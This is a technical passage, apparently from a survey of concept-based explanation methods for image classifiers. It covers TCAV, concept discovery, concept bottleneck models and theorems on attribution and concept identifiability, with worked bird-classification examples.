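TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate the activations of inputs with a concept from those of inputs without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, gave an example where this fails. A network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows has to separate the four classes, but training doesn't require it to group the striped animals. It might place tigers at $(1, 1)$, zebras at $(-1, -1)$, lions at $(1, -1)$ and cows at $(-1, 1)$. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but none can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

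Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the direction with a region. They start from a function $\kappa$ that grows as two activations get closer, and compare how densely the $N$ examples with the concept, $a_i^{+}$, and the $N$ without it, $a_i^{-}$, surround a given activation:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^{-})$$

The concept's region is roughly where $\rho$ is positive. In practice, a support vector classifier draws a similar boundary using only some of the examples. The score is the share of a class's photographs whose activations fall inside the region.

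This solves the problem of the striped animals, but the new score no longer involves the logit. It measures whether cardinals produce activations like those of red-crested birds, a similarity that later layers may not use. A network could score 1 if it represented crests perfectly but didn't use them to classify. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that their scores agreed with people's concept annotations better than TCAV's did. That is good evidence that the region captures whether a concept is present, but it doesn't show that the concept influenced the classification.

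### Concepts found by software

Users of TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically. ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class and divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, records its activation and groups similar activations with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until they settle. ACE then drops outliers and treats each cluster as a concept, with its segments serving as the concept pictures for TCAV.

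In a network trained on ImageNet, the important concepts for "police van" included the tyres and the police logo. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked as more important than the ball. The researchers checked 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48. The main advantage of concept discovery is that it can find concepts few people would have thought to test, such as jerseys.

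ACE assumes that segments with similar activations also look similar to people, and that the network responds to a resized segment much as it does to the same region in a photograph. The second assumption is doubtful. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) argue in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that stretching a segment and padding its surroundings produces artificial images and loses the original scale. They add that the segmentation does not depend on the network, so a segment may not be a meaningful unit for the network.

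Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, avoided cut-outs altogether. Their method, ICE, uses the cells of a late convolutional layer, each with one number per channel. It stacks the cells of many photographs as the rows of a table $V$ and applies non-negative matrix factorisation:

$$V = SP + U, \qquad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0$$

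Each row of $P$ is a concept direction, $S$ contains the amount of each concept in each cell, and $U$ is the reconstruction error. Since no entry of $S$ or $P$ can be negative, concepts can't cancel one another, and the method describes each cell as a sum of parts.

ICE works best at the last such layer, after which the network usually just averages over the cells and computes a weighted sum. The logit then splits exactly. If $\bar S$ and $\bar U$ are averages over the cells of one photograph,

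$$z_k = \bar S P w_k + \bar U w_k + b_k$$

The product $P w_k$ contains one fixed importance weight per concept. Suppose a photograph's average activation is $(4, 2, 2)$ and ICE has found two directions, $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, which someone has named "red crest" and "black mask". The closest fit to the activation uses 3 units of red crest and 2 of black mask. If the weights for the class "cardinal" are $(4, -1, 1)$ and there is no constant term, the logit divides as follows.

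| Part | Activation | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Red crest | 3 × (1, 1, 0) | 9 |
| Black mask | 2 × (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Unexplained | (1, −1, 0) | 5 |
| Total | (4, 2, 2) | 16 |

The unexplained part makes up a twelfth of the activation's squared length but almost a third of the logit. This can happen because the factorisation minimises errors in the activation, regardless of how much they affect the classifier's output.

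One solution, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is to discard the original final layers and classify with the concept amounts alone. They estimated that this lowers accuracy by 2–5% with 30 or more concepts. It answers Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes disagree with its model, but only for the last step, where the explanation is now the model itself. The layers that compute the concept amounts are still as hard to understand as before.

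*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorises the activations of random image crops. It takes the crops from images that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, because it aims to explain the network rather than the labels. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so crops should distort the activations less than cut-out segments do. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the directions from the factorisation fixed and calculates the non-negative amounts of them that best reproduce the image's activation.

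Late layers sometimes merge several properties into one incoherent concept. To split such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. A user can repeat this until the sub-concepts make sense.

To score importance, CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance in the output $Y$ that involves that concept, either alone or in combination with others:

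$$S_i^{T} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_i$. For the photograph in the table, the output varies as $9M_1 + 2M_2$, so the crest gets $81/85$, or 95%, and the mask gets 5%. Squaring exaggerates the difference. It also removes the sign, so a concept that lowered the logit by 9 would get the same 95%. However, in the network where either a crest or a mask is enough, the index is above zero for both features, while TCAV can give zero. This is because the index varies the amounts over a wide range, whereas TCAV takes one tiny step.

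CRAFT can also produce a heatmap for each concept by calculating how the amount of that concept depends on the pixels. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Fel and colleagues interpreted the two most influential concepts as dirt and the ski pants of people clearing snow. An ordinary heatmap of the same photograph did not indicate either concept.

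### Subspaces and sparse autoencoders

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept that takes many forms. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore define a concept as a subspace, such as the plane spanned by two directions. Their method, MCD, first writes each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible, then clusters activations that help rebuild one another. Principal component analysis finds the main directions within each cluster, and these span the concept. One extra subspace contains everything perpendicular to all the concepts.

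If a linear classifier follows the layer, every activation splits uniquely into one part $a^{l}$ per subspace, and so does the logit:

$$a = \sum_l a^{l}, \qquad z_k - b_k = \sum_l a^{l} \cdot w_k$$

Vielhaben and colleagues also measure how much of the class's weight vector the concepts cover. With $w_\perp$ for the part of $w_k$ in the extra subspace, this completeness score is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w_\perp|^2}{|w_k|^2}$$

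In the cardinal example, $|w_k|^2$ is 18 and $|w_\perp|^2$ is 12.5, so $\eta$ is 0.31, which means the crest and mask leave most of the classifier's weights uncovered. In their experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until $\eta$ reached 0.5. For a police van, they interpreted the resulting concepts as windows or livery; livery; blue lights; buildings; and tyres.

The parts would add up to the logit for any set of independent subspaces, even random ones, because the extra subspace absorbs whatever is left over. Enough random directions would even bring $\eta$ to 1. So the exact sum, which is presented as a guarantee that the concepts relate to the model's reasoning, shows only that the explanation accounts for the whole logit. Other evidence is needed to show that the concepts are the right ones.

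MCD locates concepts on a coarse grid, so the regions it shows people are blocky and often hard to interpret. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues replaced the grid cells with segments from the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines the objects and parts in a picture. Their version, HU-MCD, keeps segments that cover at least 1% of the picture and sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per picture.

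HU-MCD also avoids padding segments with a colour. It passes each segment's mask through the network along with the picture and discards activations that depend only on hidden pixels. Masking too strictly at the edges can destroy the shape of a small part, while masking too loosely can reveal the outline of a hidden object. As a compromise, HU-MCD applies the mask only after the first convolutional layer and shrinks any segment that covers more than a quarter of the picture. Grobrügge and colleagues call this strategy pragmatic and admit that it has flaws.

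Sparse autoencoders, the most recent of these discovery methods, learn a much larger set of directions. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the usual equations. An encoder turns an activation $a$ into a longer list $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from it:

$$z = \sigma(W^{\top} a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = D z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

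Each column of $D$ is a direction, and $z$ says how much of each direction to use. The function $\sigma$ sets most of $z$ to zero, for example by keeping only its $K$ largest entries. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = |a - \hat a|^2 + \lambda R(z) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $R$ penalises using many directions at once and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ discourages directions that never become active. ICE and CRAFT usually factorise the pictures of one class at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder typically learns one vocabulary for a whole dataset and uses a small part of it for each picture.

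Benou and Riklin Raviv trained one autoencoder on representations of whole pictures, with 2,048 directions and 64 in use, and another on small patches, with 8,192 directions and 12 in use. A table of non-negative weights then approximates the whole-picture concepts from the patch concepts. It can connect "bird" to local concepts such as a head or a wing. They acknowledge that these links become less reliable when a single direction mixes several meanings. The method's main assumption is that each direction has one meaning, because training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few directions and doesn't require a direction to make sense to people.

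The importance scores from different discovery methods are not interchangeable, partly because one score does not show whether a concept is evidence for or against a class.

| Method | What a concept is | Importance score | Evidence against a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Cluster of segments | TCAV score | A score below 0.5 |
| ICE | Direction | Amount × weight | A negative score |
| CRAFT | Direction | Share of output variance | Not distinguished |
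| MCD and HU-MCD | Subspace | Part of the logit | A negative score |
| Sparse autoencoder with a linear classifier | Direction | Activation × weight | A negative score |

### Attaching a name

None of these methods produces a word by itself. Researchers usually display the pictures or regions in which a concept is strongest and let people name what they see. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's clusters in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words accounted for 77% of the answers. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

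People agree fairly well about what the pictures show, but the network may have grouped them by something else. If every picture in a cluster showed a red crest against snow, people might well agree on "red crest" even if the network had grouped the pictures by the snow.

Software can also choose the name. CLIP-Dissect measures how strongly each picture in a large set activates a concept, and uses CLIP to score how well each word in a vocabulary fits each picture. It then gives the concept the word whose scores best match the concept's activations across the pictures. Benou and Riklin Raviv point out that a concept active on licence plates may be named "car", because the two appear together. They compare scores and activations patch by patch instead, which should separate the plate from the car around it. But a colour and a shape in the same place remain hard to tell apart, as they are with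 heatmaps.

### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied the built-in design described earlier. One part of the model, $g$, scores the concepts in a photograph $x$, and another part, $f$, predicts the class from those scores, so the output is $f(g(x))$. To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, developers only need to resize one layer to have one unit per concept and penalise wrong concept scores during training. Each training photograph therefore needs concept labels $c$ as well as a class label $y$.

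Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent.** The part $g$ learns to predict the concept labels, and $f$ learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. They meet only when the finished model classifies new photographs.
- **Sequential.** The part $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, so it can adapt to typical mistakes.
- **Joint.** Both parts learn together by minimising a single sum of errors:

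$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error in the predicted class and $L_C$ the error in each predicted concept. A small $\lambda$ lets the network distort the concept scores if that improves the class prediction. With a very large $\lambda$, the result approaches that of sequential training.

A decision can then be as simple as the one in the table below. Suppose the crest of a male cardinal lies flat against its head, so $g$ gives "red crest" a score of only 0.1. The last column multiplies each score by the difference between the two species' weights.

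| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for summer tanager | Cardinal minus tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crest | 0.1 | 4 | −3 | 0.7 |
| Black mask | 0.7 | 2 | −2 | 2.8 |
| Thick bill | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | | −2 | 2.5 | −4.5 |
| Logit | | 0.4 | 1.4 | −1.0 |

The model predicts "summer tanager" because the crest score is low. The thick bill doesn't affect the choice, since it counts equally for both birds. If these were the only two species, the cardinal would have a probability of 27%. A birdwatcher who notices that the crest is flattened can change its score from 0.1 to 1, which puts the cardinal ahead by 5.3 and raises its probability to 99.5%.

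These corrections are the main practical attraction of the design. Koh and colleagues simulated them on knee X-rays, with models that used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but best with all ten concepts replaced, presumably because its second part had learned from true values. One joint model with a very small $\lambda$ became slightly less accurate after corrections, which suggests that its scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named for.

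This last result shows that bottlenecks rest on the assumption that $f$ uses each score to represent what a person understands by its name. Correcting a score makes sense only if this is true. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* points out that when a beak score actually reflects other signs of the species, someone who corrects it after looking at the beak enters a value that $f$ uses to represent something else.

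The bird model also combines concepts by adding them, so it matches prototype theory better than exemplar theory, but concept models can combine them in other ways. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as $f$, which can represent rules such as "bone spurs matter only if the joint space is narrow". Corrections also worked better with this network than with a weighted sum, though they couldn't explain why. However, a concept in such a network no longer has one fixed weight, so users have to change scores and watch the output to find out what matters.

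Koh and colleagues also argued that it is better to train a network with concepts than to search for them afterwards. They trained linear classifiers, much like those in TCAV, to find the 112 bird concepts in an ordinary network, and 9% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. They added that, without a bottleneck, it is unclear how to change an activation so that only one concept changes. Their argument is good when experts already know which concepts they use, as radiologists often do, but weaker when the purpose is to discover something unexpected, such as the basketball jerseys.

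### Bottlenecks on a frozen network

Concept labels take a lot of work to collect, so later designs freeze a trained network and fit the bottleneck on top. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. Post-hoc CBM uses concept directions like TCAV's, which need only a separate set of concept pictures. Label-free CBM and LaBo use a language model to list suitable concepts for each class name. Discover-then-Name finds the directions first, by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of pictures, and then gives each direction the name whose CLIP representation is closest.

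The version that Tapli and colleagues built, CBM-Suite, shows how a bottleneck can do without human labels. A vision-language model such as CLIP measures how well each concept phrase $t_j$ matches each training picture:

$$c_j(x) = \frac{E_{\text{text}}(t_j) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here the two $E$s are the model's representations of the phrase and the picture, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the matches over the training data. A small network learns to predict these scores from the frozen network's activations, and a linear classifier learns to predict the class from the scores. The score for "red crest" therefore approximates how well another model matches the phrase to the picture, including that model's mistakes.

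Tapli and colleagues also found a serious flaw in several earlier designs. If the concept scores are a linear function of the activation, $W_c a$, and the classifier is linear too, the whole bottleneck reduces to one step:

$$W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c)\, a$$

With enough concepts, the product $W_f W_c$ can equal any linear classifier on the original activation, so the concept names don't restrict the classifier's predictions. A shorter list does restrict them, because the class weights must then be combinations of a few concept directions. In experiments, linear bottlenecks exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes even when the "concepts" were terms from Roman law or random strings of letters.

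Tapli and colleagues address this by putting a ReLU inside the part that predicts the concepts. Irrelevant concepts then lower performance by about 25 percentage points on the same task. This is an improvement because the choice of concepts now affects the result. But they warn that their final models may still suffer from leakage, meaning that a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for.

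### Accuracy, then and now

The first neural bottlenecks were somewhat less accurate than ordinary networks on birds. In 2020, Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks identified the species correctly in 76.0% of CUB images with independent training, 75.7% with sequential training and 80.1% with joint training, compared with 82.5% for the standard network. On the X-rays, the bottlenecks were slightly better than the standard network. They also did better when Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto backgrounds that predicted the species during training but were misleading afterwards. The standard network misclassified 63% of these birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck.

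Current versions have mostly closed the accuracy gap. CBM-Suite reaches 86.7% on CUB and 81.6% on ImageNet, where LaBo reported 84.0%. These differences partly reflect the underlying networks, so Benou and Riklin Raviv's comparison of methods on the same network is more informative. An ordinary linear classifier on that network's frozen activations scored 80.2% on ImageNet and 55.1% on Places, a scene dataset.

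| Method | ImageNet | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 80.2% | 55.1% |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% |

Loss of accuracy is therefore no longer a strong objection to bottlenecks, but accuracy is also poor evidence that they work as intended, as the random strings showed. The CUB audit gives another reason for doubt. Its joint bottleneck identified species with 72.6% accuracy, and a concept embedding model, a variant that also keeps a longer internal list of numbers for each concept, reached 76.9%. Classifiers given only people's concept labels for each individual photograph never exceeded 37.5%.

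A network could exceed this figure, because only one person labelled each photograph and a network may detect shades of a colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But the gap is still large, and the species-wide labels used in training probably explain part of it. They agree with the labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, and the mismatches often occur because the feature isn't visible. The audit's joint bottleneck nevertheless matched the species-wide labels 95% of the time. A network could hardly do that by detecting each feature in turn, so its concept accuracy must partly measure how well it recognises the species.

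## What has been proved about attributions and learned concepts

Theorems about explanation methods don't depend on a particular dataset. They can show that a family of methods must mislead users about some models, or that a method finds the right concepts whenever certain conditions hold. The main theorems about attributions concern what a user can infer from a score, and those about concepts concern whether a learned score or direction represents the concept it is named after.

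### What a score lets a user predict

A user who sees a high score for the crest usually wants to know how the network's output would change for a slightly different bird, such as whether the cardinal logit would fall if the crest were a little less red. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't be used to answer such questions reliably.

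Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, noted earlier for integrated gradients, means that the scores $\phi_j$ add up to the change in output from a baseline $\mu$, which may be one image or a whole dataset:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

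The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near $x$ with simple piecewise linear functions further away. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second requirement.

A model with one feature shows why the result follows. Suppose the feature is the redness of the crest, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph, and the user asks about values between 0.9 and 1.1. Completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. The table gives the outputs of three models, each linear between the listed points.

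| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.9)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1.1)$ | Score | More red near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Raises the output |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Lowers the output |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | Raises the output |

A and B get the same score but behave in opposite ways near the photograph, while A and C behave identically there but get different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any score and any behaviour near $x$, some model in the class has both. So if a rule for turning scores into answers gives "raises" with probability at least $p$ for every model where more red raises the output, it also gives "raises" with probability at least $p$ for some model where more red lowers it. In the worst case, the rule therefore does no better than one that ignores the model.

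Attributions can also mislead outside the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues considered the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution score disagrees with the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of these models.

The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. The gradient correctly shows whether a small enough change affects the output, because it measures exactly that, although the change may be too small to be of interest. Complete and linear methods also describe linear models correctly, so the theorem does not apply to concept contributions calculated at a network's last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum. It does apply to Shapley values for concepts that feed into a small neural network, because the proof does not require the features to be pixels.

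A user can also put the question to the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of a feature, and the user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that trying $n$ random values gives no false alarms and detects a real effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

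With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%. Occlusion applies the same idea with one query per region. Its result addresses a narrow question, but it comes from the model's behaviour on the altered picture rather than from a rule for dividing up credit.

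Feature rankings have a related problem. If every cardinal in the training data has both a crest and a mask, some networks may rely mainly on the crest and others, equally accurate, mainly on the mask. A single ranking for all these networks must then either misdescribe some of them or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved a general form of this result and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

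### Two meanings of "important"

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead a user about birds. Suppose half the photographs in a set show cardinals and half show other birds, and half of each group were taken in warm light, which makes everything look redder. Let $y$ be 1 for a cardinal and 0 for any other bird, and let $n$ be 1 in warm light and 0 otherwise. The classifier receives the redness of the bird, $x_1 = y + n$, and the redness of a grey rock beside it, $x_2 = n$.

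| Bird | Light | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | Warm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cardinal | Neutral | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cardinal | Warm | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rock's colour alone can't identify the species, because the two are unrelated. The bird's redness alone gives at most 75% accuracy, because a cardinal in neutral light looks as red as another bird in warm light. The bird's redness minus the rock's, $x_1 - x_2$, always identifies the species. For a cardinal in warm light, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of $(0,0)$ give the bird a score of 2 and the rock a score of −1. The gradient gives 1 and −1, which makes the rock look as important as the bird.

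This example comes, with one sign changed, from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the target by itself but helps the model remove noise from a feature that does. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading, and an attribution method will then mark age as important.

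Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a feature may get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and counterfactual explanations all violate it, as do Shapley values for at least some ways of filling in missing features. The requirement conflicts with the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues described earlier. Changing only $x_2$ from 0 to 1 changes the output of $x_1 - x_2$, so their axiom requires a non-zero score for $x_2$, which the association property rules out.

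The attribution is true of the model, since the formula contains $x_2$ and accuracy falls from 100% to 75% without it. But "important" can mean either that the model's output depends on a feature or that the feature is evidence about the target, and $x_2$ is important only in the first sense. Even then, whether the output changes depends on how $x_2$ is changed. Editing the rock's pixels changes the output, but changing the light changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and leaves the output the same, because the model uses $x_2$ to cancel the light's effect on $x_1$.

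The reply successfully defends the faithfulness of attributions, but not many of the ways people use them. A doctor who sees "age" highlighted may reject a sound model, and a scientist may conclude that age affects the disease. An auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on sex can't tell from the weight whether the model discriminates or corrects another measurement for a difference between the sexes. Tests that erase features don't settle this, because erasing a suppressor also makes the model worse.

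Concept weights can mislead in the same way. A bottleneck with concepts for "red plumage" and "warm light" could give "warm light" a large negative weight for cardinals, and a reader might conclude that cardinals are less common in warm light. One remedy, which Haufe and colleagues call Pattern, is to relate the model's output to each feature separately across the data. In the example, the output is unrelated to $x_2$, so Pattern gives the rock a score of zero. This score means that $x_2$ is not evidence on its own, but the model still needs $x_2$, so a programmer would be wrong to delete it.

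In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues use such cases to argue for formal definitions of explanation. They object that many methods have no definition of a correct answer beyond what the algorithm produces. They want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method for it, check the method by proof and on data where the right answer is known, and consider properties such as robustness last.

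This seems right, and Bilodeau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, urging researchers to define the task first. The advice is hard to follow, though, because whether a feature is a suppressor depends on how the data were generated, which is rarely fully known for photographs of birds. Haufe and colleagues also concede that no formal proof can show that a definition captures what the user wanted.

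### Sufficient but not minimal

Concept bottlenecks are meant to avoid these difficulties by forcing every prediction through named scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training doesn't do this. It rewards a score $z_j$ for making its concept $c_j$ predictable, which makes the score sufficient for the concept, but it doesn't penalise the score for containing anything else. In principle, one score could encode the whole photograph and still predict its concept perfectly.

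Suppose a concept bottleneck model gives every bird without a crest a crest score of −3. Crested birds get 4 if they have a thick bill and 2 if they have a thin one. Any positive score means "crest", so the model always classifies crests correctly. But a crested bird's score also depends on the thickness of its bill, and the layer that predicts the species can use that information.

Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage is the information about the picture $X$ that the score $Z_j$ still contains once the concept $C_j$ is known:

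$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$$

If half of the birds have crests and half of the crested birds have thick bills, the leakage in the example is half a bit, because the score carries one bit of information about the picture among crested birds and none among the others. The leakage is zero only if the score depends on the picture solely through the concept.

To reduce leakage, Almudévar and colleagues add a term that rewards the network for making each score predictable from its concept label. Under their assumptions about the distributions, this term amounts to a squared distance. Up to constants, training then minimises

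$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j \big(z_j(x) - g(c_j)\big)^2$$

where $L_Y$ and $L_{C_j}$ are the usual errors in the class and the concepts. For a yes-or-no concept, $g(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The extra term pulls the scores of 2 and 4 towards 3. The model also adds random noise to every score, which hides small differences that remain.

Accuracy can fall because the class layer loses information that it was using. On CUB, the strongest setting of $\gamma$ lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, while concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. A mild setting did not lower accuracy. The loss was much larger on MPI3D, a benchmark on which the model had to predict an object's shape from concepts that describe other properties of the scene, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such losses are not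 a defect. This is hard to dispute for MPI3D, because if the concepts don't determine the shape, a model that nearly always gets it right must be using something else. How much ordinary bottlenecks leak, and whether the leakage does any harm, are questions for experiments.

A score with zero leakage may still not measure the concept it is named after, because the definition of leakage takes the concept labels as given. CUB gives every bird of a species the same "cone beak" label, so a network could infer the label from the plumage, output exactly 3 or −3, and have zero leakage.

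### When a name fits

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, tried to define when a learned score means what a person thinks it means. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept the person understands, such as an object's size or colour. The person turns a knob, watches the network's scores and gives the knob's name to whichever score changes.

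For this to work, each score must depend on only one of the person's concepts, even when other properties of the picture change. The average score must also move in one direction as that concept's value increases. Marconato and colleagues call a set of scores aligned if it meets both conditions.

Disentanglement, the requirement that scores keep concepts apart, is a common goal in the field, but they showed that it isn't enough. A score could depend only on a bird's size and still be 3 for small birds, 1 for medium ones and 2 for large ones. A person who saw it rise from 1 to 2 to 3 would think the bird was growing steadily, when it had gone from medium to large to small.

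They also proved that aligned scores can't leak, using a slightly different definition of leakage. Under their definition, scores leak if they help predict something they should contain no information about. For example, a network might learn the shape and size of white figures that always appear in the centre of a picture. If its scores then help predict whether a figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner, they leak information about position.

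This definition usefully includes a person and recognizes that a doctor and a patient need different vocabularies. But it assumes that the person's concepts are already well defined and that someone can vary them. For concepts that can't easily be varied separately, Marconato and colleagues allow groups of scores to match groups of concepts, provided people can understand the relationship. They leave it to user studies to determine which relationships people can understand.

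Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) examined whether accurate predictions are evidence that a model has learned the right concepts in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They say that a model has the intended semantics if it meets two conditions. Its concepts must match the true ones, though they may be in a different order and each may be recoded one-to-one. Its rule for predicting the class must also correctly undo these changes.

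Their main example is a model that sees two handwritten digits and must say whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits. If the model gets no concept labels and the training pairs are all even–even, odd–odd or odd–even, it can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers 0, 0 and 1, so the model reaches perfect training accuracy without learning the digits or how to add them. It fails on an even digit followed by an odd one, where the subtraction gives −1 instead of 1.

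Bortolotti and colleagues derived a formula for the number of such shortcuts in a task, and this number can grow exponentially. They also proved that a model must learn the intended concepts and rule if the task allows no shortcuts, under assumptions that include that the concepts can always be read off the input. Concept labels would rule out the digit shortcut, so the result is most damaging for bottlenecks that learn concepts from class labels alone. In practice, a driving system could confuse pedestrians with red lights because the right response to either is to stop.

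### Many sets of concepts fit the same activations

Discovery methods have no names to begin with, so their first problem is whether there is a single right set of directions to name. If the columns of $D$ are concept directions and $z$ contains the amount of each, then for any invertible matrix $M$

$$a = Dz = (DM^{-1})(Mz)$$

The new directions $DM^{-1}$ reconstruct the activation $a$ as accurately as the old ones, so accurate reconstruction can't show that a method has found the network's own concepts. With enough directions, even random ones can reconstruct the activations.

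Requiring non-negative amounts, as ICE and CRAFT do, helps identify the concept directions only when the data are suitable. Suppose three cardinals have the activations $(3,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,3)$. Positive amounts of the directions $(1,0)$ for "crest" and $(0,1)$ for "mask" produce all three, but so do positive amounts of $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, each a blend of crest and mask. Adding a bird with only a crest, at $(3,0)$, and one with only a mask, at $(0,3)$, leaves only the original directions, because producing either bird from the blends would require a negative amount of one blend. Methods that factorise the pictures of one class at a time will rarely have such birds to work with, because nearly every male cardinal has both features.

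*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives several sets of assumptions that make the directions unique, apart from their order and scale. Every set includes the assumptions that the activation is a linear function of the true concepts and that the number of concepts is known.

| Method | What must be true of the concepts | What must be true of the network |
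|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Concept directions at right angles |
| Independent component analysis | Statistically independent, at most one normally distributed | Linearly independent directions |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis | Each changes different pixels | Linearly independent directions, and no response to changes unrelated to the concepts |

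Birds rarely satisfy the conditions in the first two rows, because each species has a characteristic combination of head and wing colours. Leemann and colleagues developed disjoint mechanism analysis for such cases. It can separate a head from a wing however strongly the two are correlated, but it may fail to separate a beak's colour from its shape, because both change the same pixels. A looser version requires only that small changes in different concepts alter the image in mathematically orthogonal ways, which changes in colour and shape might do.

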